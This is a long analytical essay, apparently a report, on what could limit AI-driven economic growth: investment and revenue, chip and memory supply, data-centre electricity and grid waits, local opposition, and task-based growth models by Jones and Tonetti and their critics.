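These starting figures are close to the real ones. Investment of nearly $1 trillion is a little under 1 percent of world output, and SK Hynix's finance chief expects cloud companies to increase their investment by more than 60 percent in 2027. If spending instead grew 2.4-fold a year, the rate needed to explain the recent growth in compute, it would reach 30 percent of output in four years.

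The world now invests about a quarter of its output, including what it spends on homes, roads and schools. AI investment could therefore reach 30 percent of output only if people consumed less and built little else. While that share was still rising, purchases of compute would grow by about 120 percent a year. Once it stopped rising, AI spending would grow only as fast as output, at 3 percent a year, and purchases of compute would grow by about 41 percent a year, almost entirely because of falling prices.

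Faster economic growth would only slightly delay reaching the ceiling. Even if output grew by 15 percent a year, AI investment would reach 30 percent of output in about ten years. Avoiding the ceiling would require output to grow as fast as investment, as it does in the AK model.

Investors might stop much earlier if AI doesn't earn enough. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $100 billion a year, according to Benjamin Todd (2026) in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That is a tenth of what companies are investing in AI. In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year before, but it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, as The Next Web (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

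By the same calculation as for a single chip, $1 trillion of chips would have to earn about $350 billion in their first year, before running costs. The real figure is lower because part of the money goes into buildings, which last much longer than chips. Much of the compute belongs to companies such as Google and Meta, which use AI in their own products and don't report what it earns there. Still, investment on this scale makes sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast.

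In late October, SK Hynix's shares were down by just over half from their mid-year peak, despite the company's record profit, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. The Bank of Korea estimates that South Korea's exports could be as much as $100 billion lower than forecast if American technology companies cut back.

### The GATE model

Epoch AI built *GATE* to calculate how investment, compute, automation and output affect each other. The simulation has three parts:

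1. Investment buys chips, chip factories and data centres, and pays for research into better hardware and software. Together these determine the effective stock of compute.
2. Part of this compute trains AI systems and the rest runs them. More compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and do more work on each task it has already taken over.
3. AI, people and other capital produce output. Some of it goes back into AI, and the cycle repeats.

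Users can change assumptions such as how easily one task replaces another or how much compute full automation needs. They can also choose whether the people whose tasks AI takes over all move to the remaining tasks or all leave work for good.

The main result is that growth can accelerate, because automation raises output, which pays for more compute and further automation. Bottlenecks, rising construction costs and limits on energy can weaken this loop. Uncertainty about how much compute it takes to automate a task can also weaken it, because it gives investors less reason to invest, so investment and automation grow more slowly.

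Much of this follows from how the model represents investment decisions. A single planner chooses all investment to give people the most valuable consumption over time, and in the basic version the planner knows the future. The model therefore shows how much investment would be worthwhile if its assumptions were true, which could be far more than real companies would risk. The planner also pays only what goods cost to make, whereas companies that buy memory from SK Hynix pay five times what it costs to make.

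Epoch AI lists other weaknesses in GATE. The model leaves out the supply of training data and treats progress in algorithms as a single number. Its list of tasks never changes, though new kinds of work might appear. It also makes no distinction between manual and office work, and because a robot needs a body as well as compute, the simulation could make physical work look too easy to automate. But it also omits all technical progress outside AI, which would add to growth. GATE is useful for finding which assumptions matter most, but its growth figures are not forecasts.

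### Whether high prices will bring enough chips

High prices should eventually end a shortage, because they make it profitable to produce more. How soon depends on the elasticity of supply, which measures how strongly production responds to price. Doubling the price of compute quadruples the amount supplied if the elasticity is two, but raises it by only 19 percent if the elasticity is a quarter.

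Higher compute prices also reduce demand. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a company that uses AI for a task only if the compute and the human time spent checking the result together cost no more than having a person do the work. If a task takes $20 of compute and $5 of checking, and a worker would charge $30, the company would switch back to the worker once the price of compute rose by more than 25 percent. Scarce chips would then go to the most valuable tasks, and automation of other tasks would be delayed.

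Chip suppliers are responding slowly. SK Hynix will invest at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) this year, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, while its revenue has quadrupled. Its operating profit in the third quarter was twice the year's planned investment, so it has the money to invest more. It plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders, although much of that comes from a one-off gain on its stake in another chipmaker.

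The company says more money won't quickly bring more memory, because new factories take years to build and each adds less output than it once did, as each generation of memory is harder to make. Suppliers are probably also cautious about building. A factory that a supplier orders today will open in about 2028, and if AI spending has collapsed by then, the supplier will have an expensive plant and no customers. Five-year contracts with deposits reduce that risk, which should make suppliers more willing to build.

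Suppliers are expanding every stage of the chip supply chain, so chips aren't a fixed input like land and don't look like a permanent limit on growth. But demand could keep growing faster than supply for a long time, which would keep chips scarce even as their number rose every year. TSMC's chairman said in October that the company couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while it built new factories.

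Even with such a shortage, AI compute could grow much faster than the wider economy. ASML's plans and better chips might sustain growth of 60 percent a year, twice the 30 percent threshold for explosive economic growth. Economic output could grow that fast only if machines could do all the essential work and the new data centres had enough electricity.

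## Electricity for data centres

Developers usually plan to finish a data centre in one or two years, but getting a new electricity supply for it can take five years or more. Many projects in the United States are now waiting for power.

The largest data centres need about as much electricity as a city. One that draws one gigawatt (GW), slightly less than the maximum at New Carlisle, uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) in a year at full power.

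### From power station to server

Gas provides about 40 percent of American electricity, and developers who need power at any hour mostly choose it. A gas-fired station burns the fuel to spin a turbine, which drives a generator. A transformer raises the voltage so that transmission lines lose less energy as heat, and more transformers lower the voltage near the servers. Before a large new customer can connect, the grid operator studies whether the extra demand would overload any equipment and which upgrades would be needed.

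| Step | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| New transmission lines | 4–8 years in rich countries |
| Connection to the grid | up to 5–10 years in many places |
| Permits | varies widely, and a refusal can end the project |

Most of these wait times are from *Key Questions on Energy and AI* by the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026), an intergovernmental body. The figure for transmission lines is from its 2025 report on the same subject. Developers can work on several steps at once, so the total wait is closer to the length of the longest step than to the sum of all the steps. A solar farm needs no turbine, but it still needs transformers, permits and a grid connection.

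Queues for grid connections have grown much longer. In December 2024, large customers, about three quarters of them data centres, had requested 63 GW from the Texas grid operator. By January 2026 their requests exceeded 230 GW, in a state whose record demand is 85 GW. Developers won't build all of this, but the operator's engineers have to study speculative requests along with serious ones. Some operators now require larger deposits or connect the most ready projects first. In Texas, a preliminary count in November found about 177 GW of requests, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026).

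New power stations also have to wait for a grid connection. American developers have proposed about 2,600 GW of generation and storage that is not yet connected, more than twice the capacity of the existing grid, according to a Goldman Sachs study cited in *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026). The median project takes about five years from application to operation.

### Demand to 2030

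The IEA expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use in five years. Its report summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts their consumption at 485 TWh in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent.

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gives the most detailed forecast for the United States. It estimates that data centres used 4.7 percent of the country's electricity in 2024 and will use 11.8 percent in 2030. The table compares these forecasts with a higher one for the world by the research firm Gartner (2026) and with the forecast of total American electricity generation in the US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026).

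| Forecast | Starting level | Later level | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World data centres (IEA) | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030 | 14% |
| World data centres (Gartner) | 447 TWh in 2025 | over 1,200 TWh in 2030 | 22% |
| US data centres (Lawrence Berkeley) | 192 TWh in 2024 | 649 TWh in 2030 | 22% |
| All US generation (EIA) | 4,425 TWh in 2025 | 4,595 TWh in 2027 | 2% |

The IEA and Lawrence Berkeley forecasts are hard to reconcile. If both were right, the United States would account for two thirds of the world's data-centre electricity consumption in 2030, up from a little under half in 2024. In early 2025, the IEA forecast that American data centres would use only about 430 TWh in 2030.

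Both organisations start by multiplying the number of chips manufacturers expect to ship by the power each one draws. The IEA also allows for delays in the power supply, but Smith and colleagues deliberately leave them out. Their 649 TWh figure is the electricity the chips would use if every data centre could get power, so it isn't evidence that the grid can supply that much.

Even with a fixed number of chips, electricity demand is uncertain because nobody knows how heavily data centres will use them. Smith and colleagues assume that servers answering users' requests run at 20 percent of capacity in 2030. If the servers ran at 30 percent and drew more power while idle, consumption would be 782 TWh. The full range of estimates is 521 to 843 TWh.

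Efficiency gains add to the uncertainty. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But people keep giving AI tasks that need more energy, and an AI agent that works through many steps can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer takes.

### Growth in supply

Data centres account for a modest part of the growth in world electricity demand. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that they will add about 93 TWh a year until 2030, while wind, solar and other renewable sources will add about 1,000 TWh a year. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that India alone should increase its consumption by more than 570 TWh over five years, which is more than all the world's data centres are expected to add.

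The shortage is mainly in the United States. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that power to US data centres has grown by 19 percent a year since 2000, and grid capacity by 2 percent. For most of that time, the gap mattered little because data centres used a small share of the total power. They now use enough for their growth to strain the whole system, and utilities are out of practice at building capacity after about 25 years of nearly flat demand.

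The EIA expects American generation to rise by 170 TWh between 2025 and 2027. If the Lawrence Berkeley forecast is right, data centres will need about 136 TWh of that, or four fifths, leaving little for electric cars, heating and new factories. Developers are expected to add 72 GW of solar and 20 GW of wind capacity over the same period. But a solar panel in the United States produces about a quarter of its maximum output on average, and nothing at night, when data centres still need power.

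After 2027, the forecasts diverge sharply. The 11.8 percent share for data centres assumes that total American consumption reaches about 5,500 TWh in 2030, a figure from the grid's reliability overseer. If supply grows as slowly as the EIA expects until 2027, it would have to grow by about 8 percent a year after that to reach 5,500 TWh. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that American consumption will rise by only a little over 420 TWh in five years, which is less than the rise Lawrence Berkeley forecasts for data centres alone over six. Given the waits for turbines and connections, the lower total seems more likely. Data centres would then either take about 14 percent of American electricity in 2030 or, more probably, open later than their developers plan.

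China is expanding its electricity supply much faster than the United States. Its demand should grow by 5.5 percent in 2026, compared with close to 2 percent in the United States, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. China already uses more than twice as much electricity, so it adds more than five times as much each year. Chinese AI companies have plenty of new power but too few advanced chips, while American companies have the opposite problem.

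China's record suggests that America's electricity supply could technically grow faster. But even at China's pace, supply would take 13 years to double. In Binder's simulation of a fully automated economy, utilities double their output in 4.3 years, which requires growth of about 17 percent a year.

### What a quarter's delay costs

A one-gigawatt data centre that runs at full power for three months uses 2.19 TWh, which costs about $175 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told a conference in Berlin that each quarter of delay to a data centre of this size loses about $10 billion in revenue, according to Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency. By his figure, the data centre's revenue is 57 times the cost of its electricity.

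Huang has an interest in a high number, because Nvidia sells more chips if customers believe that every month counts. His figure can be roughly checked against chip rental prices. New Carlisle has computing power equivalent to 700,000 H100 chips, which would bring in about $4.2 billion a quarter at October's price of $2.74 an hour if customers rented all of it all the time. If each of the newer B200 chips draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a gigawatt can run 500,000 of them. At November's price of $9.52 an hour, they would earn $10.4 billion a quarter. So his figure is possible with the newest chips, peak prices and no idle time, but most data centres would earn less.

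Much of the revenue is also delayed rather than lost. The loss depends on whether the owner has already bought the chips. If $30 billion of chips sit in a warehouse and lose 30 percent of their value a year, a three-month delay costs about $2.5 billion. An owner who can postpone the purchase loses less.

All these amounts are far larger than the electricity bill. At $800 per megawatt-hour, ten times the price assumed above, electricity for the one-gigawatt site would cost $1.75 billion a quarter, but a finished data centre could still earn more by running than by standing idle. Generating equipment also costs much less than the data centre it powers. The IEA estimates that an advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power station.

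Paying more doesn't bring power much sooner. A turbine maker with a five-year order book can't expand its factory in a month. Grid operators mostly allocate connections by queue rather than by auction, and regulators limit what many utilities can charge. The shortage therefore results largely in long waits, so developers will accept expensive and inefficient sources of power if they are available quickly.

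### Power without waiting for the grid

About a third of planned US data centres would generate their own electricity, mostly from gas, according to research by the firm Cleanview cited in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Kauf (2026) counts 47 GW of such gas projects in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, but developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of them.

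A data centre that relies on its own generators needs spare ones to cover repairs and sudden changes in load. The IEA calculates that such a site must install 30 to 70 percent more capacity than it uses. Developers can afford the extra capacity. Even at $3,000 per kilowatt, 1.7 GW of gas generation would cost about $5 billion, compared with $40 billion or more for the one-gigawatt data centre it serves. But developers have to join the same queue for turbines as everyone else, and they need more turbines because of the spare capacity. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, but doubts that this route is clearly faster on a large scale.

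Some companies avoid the wait for new turbines by converting engines from retired aircraft. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has installed eight of them in Mississippi. Audun Martinsen, an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy, told Xinhua that speed matters more to these buyers than cost or efficiency, and that converted engines can get a data centre running in about two years.

Fuel cells, another option, produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without a turbine. The bank Morgan Stanley expects US data centres to need 97 GW by 2028 and to fall 70 GW short. On-site gas, fuel cells and nuclear projects together would reduce the gap to 33 GW. Such a gap would mean that companies couldn't open some of the data centres in the forecast, or that the forecast was too high, rather than that there would be blackouts.

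The load of an AI data centre can swing by more than half its capacity within a second, which generators can't follow. Batteries can smooth out these swings and carry a site through a few hours of high demand, but they have to charge from some other source. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

Flexible demand might be the cheapest remedy. Grids are built for the few hours of the year when demand peaks, so much of their equipment is underused the rest of the time. A data centre that agrees to cut its consumption in those hours can often connect without waiting for an upgrade. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* argues that AI data centres could ease strain on the grid in this way.

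The trade looks very good for the owner. A site that shuts down for 1 percent of the year, or about 88 hours, loses 1 percent of its revenue. Opening one quarter earlier earns as much as the site would lose in 25 years of such shutdowns. But customers expect AI services to work at all hours, so the owner would have to move their requests elsewhere or run generators during the peak.

Nuclear power will take longer. By the end of 2025, data-centre companies had agreements covering 45 GW of small modular reactors, a new type that manufacturers would largely build in factories, up from 25 GW a year earlier. Many of these agreements are conditional, and the IEA expects the first reactors only around 2030. Companies have also signed contracts with existing nuclear plants. These contracts can secure power for one data centre, but they leave less for other customers unless they keep a plant open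 or expand it.

Large companies are also making long-term deals with utilities, but a large supply takes years to arrange, even for companies as rich as Microsoft and Google. Microsoft's contract with a utility in northern Indiana starts in 2028, reaches 788 megawatts in 2031 and initially runs for 20 years. In Minnesota, Google has offered to pay all the costs of connecting and supplying a new data centre, in a deal that includes 1,900 megawatts of clean power. The state regulator should decide on the deal early in 2027.

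### Local opposition and refused permits

Local opposition can stop a data centre even when the developer has the money to build it. On 3 November 2026, American voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballots. A University of Pennsylvania survey in the summer found that 61 percent of adults opposed new data centres in their area. Goldman Sachs counts 86 projects that developers have cancelled or significantly delayed since January, 76 of them because of local opposition.

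Electricity bills are one of the main reasons. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University, in a study reported by Arshad, estimate that data centres raised wholesale power prices by nearly 20 percent in the southern San Francisco Bay Area in 2025. Across four grids, data centres paid only 38 percent of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs linked to their growth. The IEA points out that new demand can also lower prices where a grid has spare capacity, because more customers share its fixed costs. Deals like Google's are partly meant to reassure residents that they won't pay for the data centre.

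A single refused permit can stop a very large project. In New Mexico, regulators have blocked a permit for the gas pipeline to a planned data centre. Oracle, the cloud company that is the site's future customer, gave the developer formal notice in September that events outside its control might affect the contract. If the site isn't running on schedule in 2028, Oracle will delay its payments.

Opposition has not stopped the boom so far. Industrial Info Resources, a market research firm, is tracking $160 billion of US data-centre projects due to start construction in the last quarter of 2026. Companies can also build in places that welcome them or supply their own power, which some states now require.

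Permits are a different kind of obstacle from shortages of turbines or transformers. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, expects large energy shortages and blames a lack of skilled workers (Fortune, 2026). Machine labour could relieve that lack, and robots might one day build transformers around the clock, but they couldn't make a county vote for a power line. Residents may be even less willing to support one if they lose their jobs to automation.

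### Whether power is a lasting bottleneck

Jason Tofsky, who heads investment banking for digital infrastructure at Goldman Sachs, says that "power is probably the forever bottleneck". The bank cites long waits for power connections, cancelled projects and debt that companies take on before securing a supply. It earns money from financing energy projects, so it gains if investors agree.

Goldman Sachs expects data centres' demand for power to rise by 170 percent between 2025 and 2030, or about 22 percent a year. A bottleneck that allows this much growth slows AI companies' plans but does not stop them.

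Another part of the bank, Goldman Sachs Alternatives, argues that chip designers, memory makers and chip factories take about 90 percent of AI's profits but aren't the physical bottleneck. This seems to conflict with SK Hynix's profits from the memory shortage and with TSMC's view that its customers have enough electricity for the chips they order. But profits are an imperfect guide to what is scarce, because a regulated utility can't raise its prices during a shortage the way a memory maker can. Most likely, chips limit how much AI compute the world can add in total, while power largely determines where and when companies can switch it on.

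The best argument that power only delays growth starts from the fact that a constant wait for power doesn't lower the growth rate. Suppose AI compute would grow by 60 percent a year if power were always available. If every data centre opened two years late, the world would have about 39 percent as much compute at any given date, but compute would still grow by 60 percent a year. Growth slows only while the wait is getting longer. If the wait increased by six months every year, growth would fall to about 26 percent a year.

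Waits have lengthened recently, so power is probably slowing growth now. The IEA says that bottlenecks have tightened since its 2025 report, making very fast growth before 2030 less likely. It expects the bottlenecks to ease after that, as manufacturers expand and grid operators reform their queues. American utilities plan to invest $1.3 trillion between 2026 and 2030. Slower building may help investors by giving demand for AI time to catch up with their spending.

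A constant delay does more harm in an economy that reinvests what it produces, because data centres that open late also start earning late, which leaves their owners less to invest in the next ones. In Binder's formula, extending the average delay from 0.3 years to two years lowers the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.35. This assumes that all new capital is delayed. If only the power supply is delayed, the effect depends on how much other equipment stands idle until it arrives.

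More efficient chips let compute grow faster than electricity use. The IEA expects AI data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, or about 25 percent growth a year. If chips also performed 35 percent more operations per unit of electricity each year, compute could grow by almost 70 percent a year, slightly faster than the 60 percent that chipmakers' plans might sustain. The electricity and chip limits are close partly because the IEA bases its forecast on expected chip production.

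The IEA also estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4 percent in 2035. But it assumes that most of the gains come in services such as office work, which need little energy. An economy in which robots mine metal and build factories would need far more.

For now, data centres can grow quickly by taking a larger share of a slowly growing electricity supply. If American data centres use 11.8 percent of the country's electricity in 2030, and their consumption keeps growing by 22 percent a year while other uses grow by 3 percent, their share will pass 30 percent around 2037. Total supply would then have to grow by almost 9 percent a year, compared with 5.5 percent in China today.

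## Tasks that stay scarce and hold back the rest

If machines can't do some essential tasks well, or if people won't let them, those tasks will hold back even an economy with plenty of chips and electricity.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described this problem in the 1960s. In his best-known example, a string quartet needs as many players and as much time to perform a piece as when it was written, while a factory worker now produces many times more per hour. As productivity raises factory wages, concert halls have to raise musicians' pay too, or the musicians will take other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

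It can also slow the whole economy. Suppose 100 workers produce factory goods and nursing care, and people want equal amounts of both. If a worker can produce one unit of either, 50 work in factories and 50 in care, and the economy makes 50 units of each. When factory workers become nine times as productive, ten are enough. The other 90 people can work in care, so output rises to 90 units of each. When factory workers become 99 times as productive, one is enough, and output reaches 99 units of each. Output can't pass 100 units of each unless the carers become more productive too.

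Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019. In their model, machines take over one task after another, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. Each newly automated task brings income to the owners of capital, but the tasks that machines already do become cheaper, and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. These effects can cancel out, so automation can continue for a very long time while growth and the capital share stay steady. The essential tasks that are hardest to improve determine how fast the economy grows. The same model allows explosive growth if AI automates every task in both production and research.

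### Seventy years of automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 draft) estimates how much of past American growth came from automation. The estimates may still change.

Like Restrepo's model, theirs adds up the work that machines and people do on each task. The list of tasks is fixed, and all of them are essential. Machines and workers each have their own productivity at every task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm replaces a worker when the cost of the machine has fallen to the cost of the worker, so at that moment the switch saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps getting better while the worker hardly improves. Total factor productivity therefore grows at the rate

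baseline + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of workers)

The baseline is how fast workers get better at a given task, plus general gains such as better products.

To use this formula, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list, for each industry, at least 100 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could do in principle. They then asked it what percentage of each task machines did in different years. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, firms automated 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

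With an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, concentrating the same workforce on fewer tasks should by itself have made labour about 2.4 percent more productive each year. The actual increase was 2.3 percent, so without this effect labour productivity would have fallen by about 0.1 percent a year. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share of income averaged 35 percent, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers.

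Workers have barely improved since 1950, apart from the effect of better education, which the official statistics count separately. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays today than one was in 1950.

The estimate also assumes that firms first automate the tasks where labour is expensive. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people, such as long calculations, tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. If the assumption holds, the gap between machines and workers is at least 3.6 points.

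They then calculated what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost, with total factor productivity rising by about 12 percent instead of 140 percent. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, because machines would have become extremely good at a few tasks and cheap as a result.

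For industries where the freeze starts in 1987, the loss is at least 57 percent of productivity growth in car-making, half in retail and software, and 20 percent in computers. These figures are lower partly because the loss had less time to build up.

If this is right, AI will contribute much more to growth by taking on new tasks than by improving at tasks machines already do.

Computing gives some independent support for a low elasticity. The share of American business income going to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, although computers had spread everywhere by then. Their price fell faster than their use grew, as an elasticity below one predicts. Computers can invert a matrix (an operation in algebra) very quickly, but Jones points out that people still have to decide which matrix to invert. The income data stop before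 most of the recent spending on AI, so they can't show whether AI will follow the same pattern.

### What infinite productivity is worth

Suppose a delivery takes 100 minutes, including two minutes of paperwork. If software makes the paperwork instant, the driver can make about 2 percent more deliveries. An economy behaves in exactly this way when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half.

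For other elasticities, Jones and Tonetti divide the economy's tasks into two groups. Let M be the work done on tasks that AI will make infinitely productive, and U the work done on all the others, each weighted by its importance. Output Y is then given by

Y^(−x) = U^(−x) + M^(−x), where x = (1 − σ)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In a competitive market, each term's share of the total equals that group's share of spending. If the M tasks receive a share s of spending, the U term equals (1 − s) × Y^(−x).

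When σ is below one, x is positive, so the M term shrinks to zero as M becomes infinite. Only the U term is left. Raising both sides to the power −1/x gives the ratio of new output to old output:

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Gain if σ is 0.3 | Gain if σ is 0.5 | Gain if σ is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of output | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
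| All cognitive work, taken as a third of output | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of output | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti report an 18 percent gain for cognitive work at an elasticity of 0.3, slightly below the exact figure. Conversable Economist reports that in a later article by Jones, replacing half of all inputs raises output by 19 percent. The formula gives that result if the elasticity is 0.2. At an elasticity of one, the gain would be infinite however small the share of inputs replaced, so the forecast depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists can't measure precisely.

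The formula also assumes that the amount of work done on other tasks stays the same. But if AI did all cognitive work, office workers would look for other jobs. Suppose they all moved into the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, and the last third of income went to other capital. With σ at 0.3, output would then rise by 48 percent instead of 19. If investment also increased the other capital in proportion to output, output would eventually reach 2.7 times its original level. Accountants would need years to become electricians, and the extra capital would take time to build, so the formula estimates the immediate gain better than the eventual one.

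### Unlimited capital with slow growth

Growth can stall even if machines keep improving forever. In the example below, spending is initially split equally between machine tasks and human tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is one half. Effective capital grows 30 percent a year and the work done on human tasks grows 0.5 percent a year, both compounded continuously.

| Years from the start | Effective capital | Output | Machines' share of income | Growth rate |
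|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 15% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 19% | 6% |
| 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 5% | 2% |
| 20 | 400 | 2.2 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 30 | 8,100 | 2.3 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

After 30 years, the economy has 8,100 times as much effective capital but only 2.3 times as much output. Output now grows only as fast as the human tasks improve. Jones and Tonetti find that this eventually happens in any economy with an elasticity below one if people always have to do some fixed fraction of tasks.

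The economy can still boom for a long time before the final slowdown, as workers move into the remaining human tasks. Suppose machines came to do 97 percent of tasks, up from 81 percent in 2023, with unlimited capital for all of them. If all workers then moved into the remaining 3 percent and were equally good at every task, the paper's formulas would give about 18 times today's output. If that increase took 30 years, output would grow 10 percent a year.

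### Two simulations of future growth

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth from 2020 on. In the simulation, the economy spends part of its output on research, which improves machines a lot and workers a little. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. They assume that ideas get harder to find, that investment takes 20 percent of output, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks stays at 0.3.

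In the first simulation, AI continues past patterns, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2 percent.

In the second case, all machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers, the same gap as in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 if no essential task is reserved for people.

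Each simulation has three versions: machines eventually do every task, they never do 3 percent of tasks, or the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the first simulation, which follows past patterns, all three versions give almost the same growth for 75 years. In the second, whether growth eventually explodes depends on whether any task stays human for ever.

The second simulation, "A.I. as a break with the past", is more extreme than its name suggests. It has the economy growing by 4.2 percent in 2020, but American output grew by about 2.4 percent a year between 2021 and 2025. If the faster improvement starts later, the explosion comes later too.

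The estimates have also changed between drafts. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti put the income gain by 2060 at 19 percent instead of 13. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critique of the work, cites a later version in which the fast simulation reaches 13 percent growth by 2040. Slides from Jones's May talk include the same figure. Growth is faster in that version even though it uses a lower elasticity, 0.2.

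### How much depends on a chatbot's estimates

The results depend heavily on the automation rates that ChatGPT supplied. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called these rates the key "weak link" in their results.

The March draft tests what happens if firms automated tasks only half as fast as the main estimate assumes. The gap between machines and workers in American business then falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The draft gives no figure for the growth lost by freezing automation in that case. With a gap that small, the method could guarantee at most a loss of a few percent of productivity growth, compared with 87 percent in the main estimate.

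Changing the elasticity has a smaller but still large effect. With an elasticity of 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated at least 57 percent of productivity growth. At 0.5, the figure is 134 percent, meaning productivity would have fallen.

The first simulation's long-run growth rate is just as sensitive to its assumptions. Growth eventually settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times population growth, where Φ measures how strongly automation leads to more automation. With Φ at 0.95 and population growing by 1 percent a year, growth would very slowly climb to 19 percent. Halving only the automation rate would lower Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3 percent.

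A chatbot's estimates of these rates may be off by more than a factor of two. Few records show how much of each task machines did in 1957. The average also depends on how finely the list divides the work, since every task counts equally. Splitting the grain harvest into cutting, threshing and loading makes farming look more automated, even though the work is the same. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure how much the answers vary, but repetition won't reveal an error that ChatGPT makes every time.

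The general argument about weak links requires only an elasticity below one and some tasks that improve slowly. These estimates matter instead for judging how soon machines might take over the remaining tasks, which is what the critics dispute.

### Whether AI could remove the weak links

Bayesian Investor accepts the model but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because general-purpose robots could do the tasks that hold growth back. Once no essential task needs a human, the low elasticity of substitution between machine and human tasks no longer matters. The remaining weak links would be things like energy.

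Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at any of these tasks that economic growth requires. Growth doesn't depend on professional sport, but it probably does depend on rewiring, since factories need electricians.

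The evidence for this forecast is stronger for office work than for physical work. Bayesian Investor points to the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and notes that the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. For physical work, the case relies on two papers on robot dexterity and on the view that only ordinary engineering problems remain. Those problems can still take years to solve, and a robot has to be cheap and reliable as well as capable.

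In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) questions Jones and Tonetti's assumption that new ideas improve machines at all tasks at the same rate, because companies have a strong incentive to aim research at bottlenecks, where a breakthrough earns the most. Companies have always had that incentive, though, so historical automation rates already include its effect. Faster progress would require AI to make research on hard-to-automate tasks more productive. Coey thinks it may, for example by helping scientists combine earlier findings.

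He also suggests adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI. In the existing model, a machine that can do a task counts as capital, so digital workers would change the forecast only if they could do tasks that people do now.

Coey's most useful objection may be that machines and workers compete at every task in the model. In practice, people often use AI to do their own work better. If AI made carers 3 percent more productive every year instead of 0.5 percent, long-run growth in the example above would be 3 percent, even if machines never replaced any carers. That is far from explosive growth, but it would make the economy much richer than the model predicts.

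Coey acknowledges that none of these critics has built and tested an alternative model. The original model already includes their main point, since its growth becomes explosive once machines can do everything. The remaining dispute is about how long it will take to automate the last tasks.

### Checking the machines' work

Checking AI's work might remain a human task. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this to become the main limit on growth. More compute makes it cheaper to produce work, but checking it takes human time, and some decisions take years to prove right or wrong. They argue that the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code because a person can check their output in seconds.

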